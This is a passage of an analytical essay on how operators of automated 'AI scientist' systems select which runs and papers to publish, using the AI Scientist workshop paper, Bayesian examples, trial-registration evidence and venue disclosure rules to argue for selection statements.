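*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) gives an example where the gap is smaller. Students' abilities follow a bell curve centred on zero, and a student passes a test with any score above zero. If each student sits the test once, a student who scores 1 has an expected ability of 0.5. If every student's score is drawn only from the passing range, as happens when students retake the test until they pass, a score of 1 implies an expected ability of only 0.10.

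When several runs test the same hypothesis, the unpublished runs are evidence about the published claim that readers don't see. Suppose each run has an 80% chance of a positive result if the hypothesis is true and a 2.5% chance if it is false. The operator makes ten runs and publishes a positive one if there are any.

| What the reader knows | Effect on the odds that the hypothesis is true |
|---|---|
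| There was one run, and it was positive | Multiplies them by 32 |
| There were ten runs, and at least one was positive | Multiplies them by about 4.5 |
| There were ten runs, and exactly one was positive | Divides them by nearly 50,000 |

Knowing the number of runs removes most of the false confidence, but only the other nine results show that the evidence is against the effect. The last row is extreme because the example allows only for a strong effect or none. A weak effect that gave a positive result in 20% of runs would fit one positive in ten slightly better than no effect would. A reader with all ten results might therefore still believe in a weak effect, but not in the strong one the published paper seemed to show.

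The AI Scientist's successful workshop paper falls into this category. The team made eight attempts at the paper's experiment, and any other attempts that produced results would bear directly on its claim that the penalty doesn't help. It is hard to guess which way the choice biased the claim, because the workshop welcomed negative results and the team was not looking for a positive one.

### Runs on different hypotheses

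Suppose instead that each of ten runs tests something different. The nine other papers then contain no direct evidence about the tenth paper's claim. For example, an operator who leaves out a failed study of crop pests has not withheld evidence about mislabelled photographs. *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) explains that, under the simple prior, samples from one treatment give no information about another treatment, but samples from the same treatment can be informative about each other.

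The reader still needs a prior. In another simulation, Yekutieli generated 100,000 true effects, most of them close to zero, and a noisy measurement of each. He selected the 932 most striking measurements and calculated a 95% interval for each. When he used the correct prior, about 95% of these intervals contained the true value. When he used a flat prior, which treats every value as equally likely, only 65% did, although the figure for the same prior was about 95% across all 100,000 measurements.

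The correct prior for a reader of AI-generated papers depends on how often the system's ideas are true. A system might test 100 different hypotheses, with the same chances of a positive result as before, 80% for a true hypothesis and 2.5% for a false one. If ten of the hypotheses are true, the system will get about eight true positives and two false ones, so a positive paper is right 78% of the time. If only one is true, a positive paper is right only 24% of the time.

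A single positive paper might read the same in both cases, but the pool would contain about ten positive papers in the first case and three in the second. So the share of the other papers that came out positive helps a reader judge how much to trust the published claim, even when those papers don't bear on it directly.

Many real pools mix repeated runs of one idea with runs of other ideas. The invented company's 40 runs covered four ideas with ten seeds each. The nine unpublished runs of the published idea are evidence about its claim, while the 30 runs of the other ideas help show how often the system's ideas work out. A reader who knew only the total of 40 couldn't tell how many runs were of each kind.

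### The last person to choose

Each agent can report accurately on its own run, and the orchestrator can report accurately on its ranking. The researcher knows that she kept four ideas out of 30 and submitted two papers out of five. If she described all of this accurately when she submitted the two papers, her account would still become incomplete once the press office chose to announce only one of them.

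The disclosure therefore has to come from whoever makes the last choice, because everyone else reports before the selection is finished. That person often knows the least about the earlier choices. The press office has seen two papers and may not know there were 40 runs, so it can give a full account only if the researcher passes on her numbers and the orchestrator's. The conference's reviewers also select papers, after the researcher and before the press office, but they can't supply the numbers because they see only what the company submits.

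An operator could try to avoid the problem by having the agent submit its own paper, with nobody choosing afterwards. The agent's report would then be enough if the operator launched only that run and would have allowed the submission whatever the result. The agent can't know whether either condition holds, so the operator would still have to state both.

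## Is choosing among the outputs a fault, or ordinary scientific judgement?

Choosing which work to send out is ordinary scientific judgement, and an operator who sent reviewers every output would do more harm than one who picked a few. Choosing becomes a fault if the operator picks runs for their favourable results, because the published findings may then be wrong. Making claims that depend on the discarded outputs without mentioning those outputs is also a fault. The AI Scientist's developers had good reasons for choosing, and the choice does not undermine their claim that the system could write a paper that passes review, but it does weaken some claims people have made about the system's autonomy and cost.

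### The developers' defence

Yamada and colleagues defend the choice by saying they were testing only whether the AI Scientist could produce "at least one paper that survives peer review". Choosing among the outputs doesn't undermine that claim, which needs only one success. They also wanted to improve the system before measuring how often it could succeed. This reason is weaker, because a success rate for the 2025 version would have given them a baseline for measuring later improvements.

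The team also argues that the system would have generated similar papers anyway if run with enough seeds. People would then have made only the final choice, and the team could have avoided even that by sending every paper to review, which it did not want to do. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* repeats a year later that without the filtering, the same papers would still have existed in their final form, alongside others and at a greater total cost.

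This is true but incomplete. Picking a draft doesn't change its text, and if nobody had picked ideas, the team would have had to run all of them. The three chosen ideas took 30 attempts, so all 161 would have taken about 1,600 at the same rate. Jeff Clune, one of the project's senior researchers, estimated the cost of a paper at about $140, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. If that is the price of one attempt, running every idea would have cost about $225,000 instead of $4,200. A company could afford that, so the developers could have done what they describe.

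However, the argument applies only to filtering. The team also changed the system's instructions and chose the pest photographs, and the pest paper would not have existed without those steps. The argument also doesn't support a claim about how often the system succeeds, because a success rate would have to count the "other papers" too.

The number of attempts also matters for claims about cost. Scientific American compares the AI Scientist's 15 hours and $140 with the full semester that a graduate student might need for a first workshop paper. But those figures cover one paper, and the team made 30 attempts to get one that passed. The total could be as much as 30 times the quoted figures, or $4,200 and 450 hours of running time, plus the hours that researchers spent reading drafts. That is still cheap compared with a semester of a student's time.

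The developers' other reason for choosing was to limit the reviewers' workload. The workshop had 40 other submissions, so sending in all 37 drafts would have nearly doubled the number of papers to review. With three reviewers per paper, the extra 34 drafts would have required 102 more reviews. This is a good reason to submit only three papers, but it doesn't explain why they had to be the best three. Three drafts picked at random would have taken the reviewers just as much time and given a fair, if very rough, estimate of the success rate.

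The developers could reply that a random draft might have had missing figures or question marks in place of references, and that sending such a draft to volunteer reviewers is rude. They could have met both concerns by discarding the drafts with these defects, drawing three at random from the rest, and reporting how many they had discarded. The reviews would then have measured how good the system's presentable drafts usually are.

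### The comparison with a professor

Yamada and colleagues compare their choice of outputs to a professor reviewing the work of many students or teams and deciding what is ready to submit. They compare their earlier choice of ideas to deciding which experiments to fund. They use "meta-selection" to mean that people decided what to run and what to submit, while the system did everything within each run.

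Comparing the team to a professor works well for responsibility, because somebody has to answer for the work a laboratory releases and a program can't. But professors normally send drafts back with comments, and nobody told the AI Scientist what was wrong with its manuscripts.

The comparison with a professor choosing among students' papers works less well for credit. A professor's name is usually on the paper, and readers credit the whole group, including its supervisor. But the workshop experiment was supposed to show what the system could do on its own. If a professor wanted to prove that a student could do research unaided, and picked the student's paper from 24 drafts, colleagues would want to know about the other 23.

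Outsiders can make the same mistake when they compare the system with a student. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student would certainly get one paper in three into a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. Even this faint praise may be too generous, because her hypothetical student presumably wrote three papers and submitted all of them.

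The professor's students would also normally be working on different projects. Eight attempts at one experiment are more like one student repeating it eight times. The professor can properly discard seven of them if they failed because the equipment was broken, but not because they gave an unwelcome answer.

People supplied some judgement that the system did not reliably have. The team required, among other things, that the code implement the idea correctly, and the *Nature* article lists incorrect implementation among the system's common failures. In the version that Yamada and colleagues describe, an experiment passed the system's own checks if its code ran and a model that can read images found no fault with the plots. A language model then chose among the passing experiments based on factors such as performance, the course of training and the quality of the plots. An experiment could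 do well on all of these without testing its hypothesis, and people had to catch the experiments where this happened.

The developers seem to have automated part of this checking since. The *Nature* version of *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* describes a separate model that criticises the code after each experiment, and the April 2025 report doesn't list that model. People weren't especially reliable checkers either, since they submitted a paper whose test questions were mostly in its training data. But their checks were part of how the paper was chosen, and a laboratory that bought the system would have to do its own.

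### What "fully AI-generated" can mean

Sakana AI described the submitted papers as "entirely generated end-to-end by AI". The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) calls the successful one "fully AI-authored", and UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an "AI Scientist" that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) refers to "the entirely AI-generated scientific paper", which suggests that the team submitted only one. Scientific American goes further, saying the system wrote it "without human involvement". The Decoder's *AI generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal* tells readers in just one extra sentence that people provided the topic and selected the most promising papers.

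A defender of the label can point out that we normally credit a text to whoever wrote it. An editor who picks one poem from a pile of submissions doesn't become its co-author. The label also marks a difference from Carl, whose papers included sections that people had written or polished. If choosing counted as writing, there would be no simple way to describe that difference.

A critic can reply that choosing from a large enough pool amounts to writing. Someone who searched an astronomical number of random strings of letters for a good poem would have to know what a good poem looks like, and the process that generated the strings would deserve none of the credit. The critic can add that the developers claim to have automated the scientific process "end to end", which includes deciding whether a result is ready to submit. The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer could have made that decision,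 but according to the developers' accounts, people read the manuscripts and chose which to submit.

For the successful paper, people chose from 25 ideas, eight attempts and 24 drafts. That makes at most 25 × 8 × 24 = 4,800 combinations, and picking one of them takes about 12 yes-or-no answers. Specifying the text of a four-page paper would take thousands. Nearly all the content therefore came from the system, which would not be true of a paper picked out of random letters.

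Twelve answers can still make a large difference to quality. If the 24 drafts were independent and people could rank them perfectly, the best would on average be 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, or better than about 97% of what the system produces from that idea. So the defender is right that the AI produced the content, and the critic is right that people may have contributed a lot to its quality. It would be accurate to describe the work as "written by AI and selected by people", but not as done "without human involvement".

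The label would need no qualification if a program had chosen the papers. The developers could have had the Automated Reviewer rank the 37 drafts and submitted its top three. Selection would then have been part of the system, and the cost of a submission would have included the cost of generating the rejected drafts. The program would probably have chosen less well than people did, given its high rate of false approvals, but the result would have been a much better test of autonomy.

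### Choosing by topic, soundness or result

The operator's selection criteria matter more than whether the operator selected at all. Some criteria affect only what readers believe about the system, while others can also make the paper's findings wrong.

| Criterion | Effect on the paper's findings | Effect on claims about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that fit the topic, chosen before any run | No bias towards lucky results | Hides how many ideas were unsuitable |
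| Code that works and tests the idea | More trustworthy, if the check ignores the result | Makes its experiments look more reliable than they are |
| Tidy formatting and complete references | Little | Makes its drafts look cleaner than they usually are |
| Appeal to reviewers | Depends on what the reviewers like | Overstates how often its papers would pass |
| Favourable results | Can make a false finding look true | Overstates how often its ideas work |

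Suppose an operator has eight equally noisy attempts to test a new training method that makes no difference. If the operator picks any attempt with correct code, the reported improvement will be zero on average, but if the operator picks the attempt with the largest improvement, it will average about 1.4 standard errors. Either way, the operator submits one paper out of eight and could truthfully say that nobody edited it, but only the second way of choosing biases the finding.

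Discarding faulty attempts can become a way of selecting favorable results if people look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them. Suppose 20 attempts test the same useless method, and ten contain a bug. In five of those ten, the bug produces a false improvement. If the operator checks all 20 and discards the faulty ones, the remaining ten all correctly show no improvement. If the operator checks only the 15 that show no improvement and discards the five faulty ones, 15 attempts remain, and five of them show a false improvement. The share of attempts showing a false improvement has risen from a quarter to a third, even though every discarded attempt was faulty.

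The AI Scientist's developers never listed favourable results as a criterion. Selecting by the three criteria in the *Nature* article (topic, correct code and formatting) does little to distort the paper's findings. But the two earlier accounts also mention quality, which is hard to judge in a manuscript without noticing how the experiment turned out. The team also discarded attempts that produced no working result in the early stages. This was a check for soundness if the code crashed, but selection for results if the method did not help.

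The workshop, however, invited interesting failures, so choosing papers its reviewers would like could have favoured a clear negative result over a muddled positive one. A reader who knew only the selected papers might then overestimate how often the system's ideas fail in instructive ways.

The system can also select for results before any person sees a paper. According to the supplement to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, a run moves from tuning to its main experiments once the code beats the baseline, the standard method it is trying to improve on. Yamada and colleagues describe an earlier rule that required training to settle down and the code to work on at least two datasets. Under the baseline rule, ideas that never beat the baseline may be less likely to become papers. If so, an operator who picked one of the finished papers at random would still draw from a pool that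 leans towards positive results.

### Sparing reviewers without hiding failures

Conferences badly need operators to filter their output. Clune expects "a lot of slop and garbage" in the short term. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that AI-written papers would probably make things much worse for an already strained system. The main conference doesn't allow purely AI-written submissions, but Sui admits conferences usually can't detect them reliably.

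If Analemma had sent all 166 FARS papers to a conference with three reviewers per paper, they would have needed 498 reviews. Analemma instead posted them on a public page, which spared the reviewers and still let readers see everything. Filtering submissions can therefore spare reviewers without keeping the discarded papers secret.

Secrecy about discarded attempts hurts other researchers. Sakana AI's argument for publishing negative results applies equally to the attempts that an operator discards. Because the AI Scientist compares its ideas only with published work, an idea that failed in somebody's unpublished run will look new. Other systems that check the same way could repeat the failure, and if one got a positive result by chance, its operator might publish it.

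### Adding to a biased literature

In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that AI scientist systems learn from a literature that already contains too many positive results and will make that bias worse. Chauhan gives three reasons: search tools tend to find the positive papers, language models turn mixed evidence into a confident story, and automated reviewers reward confident stories.

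One example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. Early studies supported it, but a large replication across many laboratories found little sign of the effect. A system that retrieved only the early studies could propose new treatments based on the theory and cite many real papers, and an automated reviewer might approve the proposals.

Chauhan measures the bias in a field with what the paper calls the null result gap:

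gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share of published hypotheses that are true

Chauhan estimates the gap for psychology at 0.56. This subtracts the 36% replication rate found by a well-known project that repeated 100 studies from an assumed 92% of published papers that claim success. The estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. Chauhan calls all three order-of-magnitude estimates and gives none for machine learning, the AI Scientist's field.

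The evidence that AI systems amplify the gap is much weaker. Chauhan assigns a multiplier to each stage (1.4 for searching, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for reviewing) and multiplies them to get 2.18. Chauhan drew on related research to choose these values, such as a finding that language models overgeneralised in 26–73% of their summaries of scientific papers. But nobody measured the multipliers on an AI scientist system, and Chauhan describes them as "first-order estimates, not direct measurements".

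Chauhan also shows that smaller multipliers still give an amplification of 1.52 or 1.33. This adds little, because the model requires every multiplier to be at least 1, which rules out any reduction in bias. A system that searched for failed replications and retractions might reduce it. Multiplying the gap for psychology by 2.18 also gives 1.22, although a gap between two shares cannot exceed 1. The mechanism is plausible, and the example of ego depletion shows how it could work, but the size of the effect is unknown and 2.18 should not be quoted as a measurement.

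Chauhan writes about the literature that systems read, not about operators choosing among runs, but the papers that operators publish become part of that literature. The formula shows how much selection for results could add. In an earlier example, a system tested 100 hypotheses, of which ten were true, and got about eight true positives and two false positives. If the operator publishes all 100 papers, about 10% report success and 10% of the hypotheses are true, so the gap between the two is almost zero. If the operator publishes only the positive papers, all of them report success but only 78% are right, so the gap is 0.22. If only one of the 100 hypotheses were true, publishing only the positive papers would make the gap 0.76.

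Selecting for soundness does the opposite, because it removes false positives caused by faulty code. But the formula leaves out some of what selection hides. If a field published all its true successes and none of its failures, the gap would be zero, but researchers would still waste time repeating the failures.

To fill this gap, Chauhan proposes machine-readable databases of failed and null results that record the hypothesis, method, outcome and effect size. Operators of AI scientist systems could contribute to these with less work than human laboratories can, since somebody usually has to write up a failed human experiment, while an automated run leaves behind its code, its logs and often a finished manuscript. But many discarded runs failed because of a bug, and a null result from faulty code is no evidence against the hypothesis. Each entry would therefore have to state whether anyone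 had checked the code. Operators who select for soundness have already checked it for at least some of their runs.

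## What would the operator have to disclose, and how could it be checked?

The operator would have to state how many ideas and runs there were, what changed between them, who chose the published output and by what rule, and what happened to the rest. This fits on half a page. Checking it is harder, because records can prove that a run took place but not that there were no others. Only an outsider who launches the runs can be sure of the number. Two venues that invite AI-generated papers, the Agents4Science conference and a workshop planned for NeurIPS 2026, ask how much humans contributed, but neither asks how many papers the operator chose from.

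### What a selection statement contains

A selection statement is the operator's account of the pool, the rule of choice and who chose. It should give:

- the number of ideas the system generated, and how many someone kept;
- the number of runs started for each idea;
- how many of those runs crashed, how many the operator stopped, and how many finished;
- any changes to the prompts, the data or the system between runs;
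- the rule for choosing among the finished outputs;
- the date on which the operator fixed that rule, and whether anyone had seen results by then;
- who applied the rule, and what they could see when they did;
- what became of the other outputs, including any that went to other venues.

A single total would not be enough, because it would mix repeats of the published idea with runs of other ideas.

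The operator should report the number of crashed runs and the number of stopped runs separately. A crash usually has nothing to do with whether the hypothesis is true, but an operator who stops a run may have done so because the results looked poor. That would be selection by result, even though the run never produced a paper, so the operator should also give a reason for each stop.

The date the operator wrote its selection rule matters because almost any choice fits some rule. An operator with 34 papers could pick a favourite, notice that it has the clearest figures, and truthfully report choosing the paper with the clearest figures. Writing the rule down before seeing the papers prevents this.

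If a program made the choice, the operator should also disclose its instructions and any earlier versions of them. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* gives an example. With its usual instructions, written for a top conference, the Automated Reviewer rated all three workshop submissions below the bar. After The AI Scientist's developers recalibrated the instructions for a workshop, it rated one paper above the bar, the same one the human reviewers liked. A random pick from the three would match the reviewers a third of the time, so the match is weak evidence that the program chooses well. It would be weaker still if the developers had tried several versions of the instructions or already knew the reviewers' scores.

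### What counts as one of the n

A run belongs in the count if the operator would have put its output forward had it turned out well. This rule settles most cases, but it depends on the operator's intentions, which nobody else can check. Listing each kind of run separately is therefore safer than giving a single total.

The operator would have to disclose crashed runs, because leaving them out can hide large differences between systems. The developers ran the older AI Scientist with several language models, each starting from 51 ideas about diffusion models (networks that learn to generate data by removing noise). The finished papers had an average score of 2.97 with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 2.81 with GPT-4o. But the system finished 37 papers (73%) with Claude and only 16 (31%) with GPT-4o, which struggled with LaTeX, the typesetting language that the papers use.

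It is harder to decide whether a pilot run counts as a candidate. A pilot on the real topic counts if the operator would have submitted a good paper from it, unlike a run that only tests whether the software starts and whose output would have been deleted anyway. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) addresses this problem for studies of how AI agents behave, for instance in economic games. Vaccaro wants researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried in pilots, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts first has not necessarily done anything wrong, but may have kept the last one because it gave the expected result.

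Trying several prompts can also inflate a success rate. Suppose an operator tests ten prompts with four runs each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 10%. On average, the best-performing prompt will succeed in 36% of its four runs. If the operator reports only those runs, the rate will be far too high, and readers could not tell from the four logs. To get a fair estimate for that prompt, the operator could run it forty more times without changing it, and list the first forty runs as development.

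The choice of set-up can reverse a finding. Vaccaro simulated an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher who reported only one combination could have concluded that language models show human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the opposite.

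Whether runs of older versions count depends on the claim. If a company claims that version 5 of its system succeeds in two runs out of ten, the runs of versions 1 to 4 don't belong in that rate, provided that the company stopped changing version 5 before the ten runs began. But if the company announces that "our system" got a paper accepted, and would have announced the same thing about version 2, the earlier runs count because they were also chances to succeed.

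An orchestrator adds another level of selection. If it launches ten runs and returns the best one, and the operator starts it four times, the operator has four candidates to choose from, but there were 40 runs in all. A customer could reasonably treat the orchestrator as the product and count four candidates, as long as the stated price of each covers all ten runs.

### A statement for the AI Scientist's submissions

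The statement below covers the three workshop papers and is based on the developers' accounts from 2025 and 2026. Cells are empty where the information is missing from those accounts.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ideas generated | 161 (25 in core machine learning and 136 applied), though the 2025 report gave about 40 in all |
| Ideas kept | Three, which people picked |
| Pilot runs | |
| Runs started | 30 "experimental attempts" (8, 6 and 16) |
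| Runs that crashed or that the team stopped | |
| Finished drafts | 37 (24, 7 and 6) |
| Number of runs behind those drafts | |
| Known changes to prompts and data | A new prompt for applied ideas; a choice of dataset for the pest paper |
| Other changes to prompts or system | |
| Rule of choice | Fit with the workshop, code that works and tests the idea, complete formatting; also coherence and scientific quality |
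| Date on which the team fixed the rule | |
| Who chose | Developers of the system, who read the manuscripts |
| Other venues | None |
| Result of the submissions | One above the threshold, two rejected |
| What became of the other 34 drafts | |

This is more than most developers have disclosed, and the team could probably fill in much of the rest. The example logs in the supplement to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* come from a later run, in August 2025. That run's folder name contains a date, a time and an attempt number. If the team named its workshop folders the same way and kept them all, a list of the names would show how many runs it started and when. Yamada and colleagues also released data from the workshop experiment and the system's code, which may cover part of the last row.

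The most important missing detail is when the developers set their three criteria. They published them about a year after the workshop, so readers can't tell whether the criteria guided the choice or were written afterwards to describe it. Dated documents may exist, because the University of British Columbia's research ethics board approved the study and the team had agreed in advance to withdraw any accepted paper. If one of those documents contains the selection rule, publishing that page would settle the question.

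### Ways to check the statement

Readers could trust the operator's statement or ask for supporting evidence. The options differ in what they reveal and what resources they require.

| Remedy | What readers learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A stated count | The size of the pool, if the operator is honest and careful | A few minutes |
| A random draw from the pool | A rough but fair success rate | Reviewers' time on weaker papers |
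| Release of every output | The full range of quality, and the other results on the same hypothesis | Weak papers in public, and readers' time |
| A rule registered before the runs | Whether the operator fitted the rule to the results | Less freedom to change course |
| Runs by an outside party | A success rate that doesn't depend on the operator's word | Access to the system, and the price of the runs |
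| Provider-held or time-stamped records | The dates of the recorded runs, and a minimum number | Some loss of confidentiality |

An operator can lie about the number of runs, or delete a folder before counting them. Still, requiring a count would probably fix most omissions, because operators often leave runs out without meaning to deceive anyone. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, apparently left some early dry runs out of their list. Readers will also start to suspect operators who don't give a count, since those who made only one run will be glad to say so.

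To draw papers at random, the operator could publish a numbered list of finished papers and use a later lottery result to choose which ones go to review. If reviewers passed five of 20 papers drawn this way, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 9% to 49%. An operator could cheat by removing weak papers from the list before publishing it. Hiding whole batches would help much less, because batch averages vary far less than individual papers do. If an operator secretly made five batches of 40 independent papers and published only the best batch, that batch's average would be about 0.18 standard deviations above the system's true average. The best of the 200 papers would be about 2.7 standard deviations above the true average.

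Releasing every output lets readers make their own selection and look for other results on the same hypothesis. The developers of FARS released all of its finished papers, and the organisers of the 936-agent study opened a large archive. But readers have to trust that nothing is missing, because the operator can leave out a batch and the released files will look just as complete. Numbering the runs consecutively exposes a run missing from the middle, but not a separate series that the operator never mentions.

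Registration means filing a dated plan in a public registry before starting. The plan might be to run three ideas with ten seeds each and submit the paper that a named program rates highest. In Vaccaro's template, researchers also give the exact model version, the full wording of every prompt, the limits on retries, and the rules for excluding faulty outputs. An operator can get around this by doing the runs first and registering afterwards, or by registering 20 plans and mentioning only the one that worked. Readers could find all 20 plans in a searchable registry if the operator had to register them under the same name.

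Operators could make it harder to register a plan after seeing the results by taking their seeds from a public random number that did not exist when they registered, such as the next week's lottery result. A lucky run from the week before would then have the wrong seed. This would work best for training small networks on the operator's own computer, where someone else can repeat the calculation from the seed, and less well for commercial language models, which may not give the same answer twice. The operator could also still use secret early runs to find out which idea was likely to work.

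If an outside party launches the runs, the operator can't hide any of them. Epoch AI's fixed-budget run on FrontierMath Erdős is a close example in mathematics. At the prices quoted for AI Scientist-v2 and ScientistTwo, 20 runs would cost between $120 and about $75,000, and somebody would then have to judge the papers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, gives another reason to prefer new runs to inspecting records. In research it describes, repeating an agent's work with one step changed identified the decision responsible for a result far more reliably than asking a model to read the record.

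The operator could still give the outsider a system that secretly launches 40 runs whenever someone asks for one. An outsider who pays the bill would probably notice this. An operator could also tune the system to the outsider's questions after learning what they are. Outside runs also can't show how many runs the operator made to get a paper that came out last year, and the exact system may no longer be available. When Luo and colleagues tested AI Scientist-v2, they had to replace the model that wrote its code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Anthropic had deprecated it in August 2025, months after the workshop.

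Companies that sell access to language models keep their own billing records, so with the operator's permission, a provider could confirm how much a project was charged in total. If an operator reported ten runs, which normally cost about $5 each, but the provider had billed the project $1,000, the operator would have to explain the other $950. An operator could still hide runs by using a second account, another provider, or a freely available model on private computers.

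The operator can time-stamp runs without the provider's help. Before each run, the operator computes a fingerprint of the plan (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) and posts it in a public log. Each new record includes the fingerprint of the one before, so removing run 7 would break the link between runs 6 and 8. This assures readers that the recorded runs are real and in the right order. But the operator can still leave a run unrecorded, or keep two chains and publish the better one.

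For a workshop paper, the operator probably only needs to state how many outputs the system produced and give a dated rule for selecting among them, since the stakes are low and a false statement can damage the operator's reputation. A company that quotes a success rate to customers should release every output or let someone else run the system.

### What trial records and registration revealed

In medicine, records held by an outside body have exposed how selectively trial results are published. Drug companies seeking US approval have to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about their trials, whatever the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with what journals published about those trials.

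| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of those published in journals appeared positive. The published results also made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the FDA's data did, with increases of 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

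Two kinds of selection produced this gap. Leaving 23 trials unpublished resembles between-run selection, while publishing 11 disappointing trials as if they had succeeded resembles within-run selection. If the journals had reported those 11 accurately, 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have looked positive. Unpublished trials therefore account for about half of the rise from 51% to 94%, and misleading reports for the other half. Similarly, even a perfect count of AI runs would not address within-run selection.

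Registration seems to reduce the second problem. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published afterwards.

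The likely explanation is that researchers who have registered a main outcome can't switch to a more favourable one after seeing the data. But the study compares two periods, and other things changed between them. For instance, patients in later trials may have received better standard care, leaving less room for a new drug to help. The study is also weak evidence about unpublished trials, because large public trials like these are hard to abandon quietly.

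Psychologists have tested a stronger form of registration, the registered report. A journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the researchers have any results, so neither side can drop it for being negative. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

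Some of that difference may arise because researchers often use registered reports to repeat studies they doubt, and the hypotheses in those studies may be wrong more often. Still, a gap of 52 percentage points is hard to explain by choice of topic alone, because psychologists would then have to be right about nearly everything they test in ordinary papers. Vaccaro cites this study among the early evidence that registration is working.

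A registered report would suit an AI scientist system well. A workshop could accept a plan for ten runs on one question and agree to publish a single report on all ten. The operator would then gain nothing by hiding disappointing runs.

### How AI runs differ from trials

Clinical trials are expensive and hard to hide. The antidepressant trials had an average of 170 patients each, and doctors, hospitals and ethics boards knew about them. An AI run may leave no record except a folder on the operator's computer and a few dollars on a bill. Vaccaro compares fields by how much freedom researchers have and how much another attempt costs. Experiments on people allow many choices, but each new attempt is expensive. Standard machine learning tests are cheap to repeat, but the test data and scoring are fixed. Experiments with AI agents are cheap to repeat and allow many choices, and the same is true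 of an AI scientist system's runs.

The speed of AI research also weakens registration. An operator could finish a run overnight, register the plan in the morning and announce the result a few days later, whereas a company couldn't finish a two-year trial and then register it as new without many people noticing. The drop from 57% to 8% in heart trials is therefore not a forecast of what registration would do for AI-generated papers.

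The FDA can also refuse to approve a drug if the company withholds trials. No authority has comparable power over AI scientist systems. A conference can reject a paper if the operator won't answer its questions, but the operator can still publish and announce the paper on a website.

In some ways, disclosure is easier for AI runs, because each run leaves records. An honest operator could release them in an afternoon, apart from anything confidential. The evidence from medicine and psychology shows that selection can badly distort a literature and that outside records help, but it gives less reason to think that voluntary registration would stop an operator who wanted to cheat.

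### What venues ask for

Agents4Science, held in October 2025, had the most detailed rules. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes two compulsory checklists. One covered methods and ethics and followed NeurIPS standards. Authors used the other to rate AI involvement in developing the hypothesis, designing and carrying out the experiment, analysing the results, and writing. They rated each stage on a four-level scale, from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI.

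Those four stages don't include selecting which paper to submit. An operator who generated 50 papers and submitted the best could truthfully report the highest level of AI involvement at all four. Of the 253 complete submissions, 23.3% had that rating at every stage, but the ratings don't show how many papers each submission was chosen from. Agents4Science also asked human co-authors to document their contributions clearly. A conscientious operator might have mentioned choosing the paper, but Agents4Science didn't ask about it in its published guidance.

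The organisers were more open about their own selection. They reported receiving 315 submissions, rejecting 62 as incomplete, sending the 79 with the highest AI scores to human experts, and accepting 48. They also made the submitted papers, reviews and checklists public. Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt similar checklists, which would be a natural place to ask about the pool.

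AutoResearch's *Workshop on End-to-End Autonomous Scientific Research with Robot and AI Scientists* (2026), planned for NeurIPS in December 2026, has a separate track for AI-authored papers. Authors in that track must name the system they used, provide a transcript with logs, code and prompts, and disclose human involvement and the level of supervision. This covers much of what Luo and colleagues want venues to require in the way of logs and code. But the transcript would normally cover only the run behind the submitted paper, and the call for papers doesn't require authors to report other runs.

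The main conferences focus mostly on whether human authors used AI. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found statements about AI use in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference, and in 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026. Both conferences had disclosure policies, but some authors without a statement may not have used AI, so these figures are not compliance rates. A reader can't tell those authors from the ones who used AI and didn't disclose it. Everyone should therefore have to answer a question about the pool of runs, even if the answer is "one run".

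The NeurIPS paper checklist comes closer. Its guidance on computing resources asks authors to disclose whether the whole project needed more computing than the reported experiments, for example because of preliminary or failed experiments. An operator who discarded 39 of 40 runs would have to answer yes, but so would nearly every human team that had tried something that failed. The guidance doesn't ask for the number of attempts.

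The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* includes "n + selection rule" in a reporting checklist and counts 67% of 24 systems as meeting it. That seems high, given how few developers state how many outputs they discarded. Because the requirement is so brief, some systems may meet it when their developers report the number of papers they evaluated, which can be much smaller than the number generated. A venue could avoid this by asking, "How many runs did you start before choosing this paper, including failed runs and pilots, and who made the choice?"
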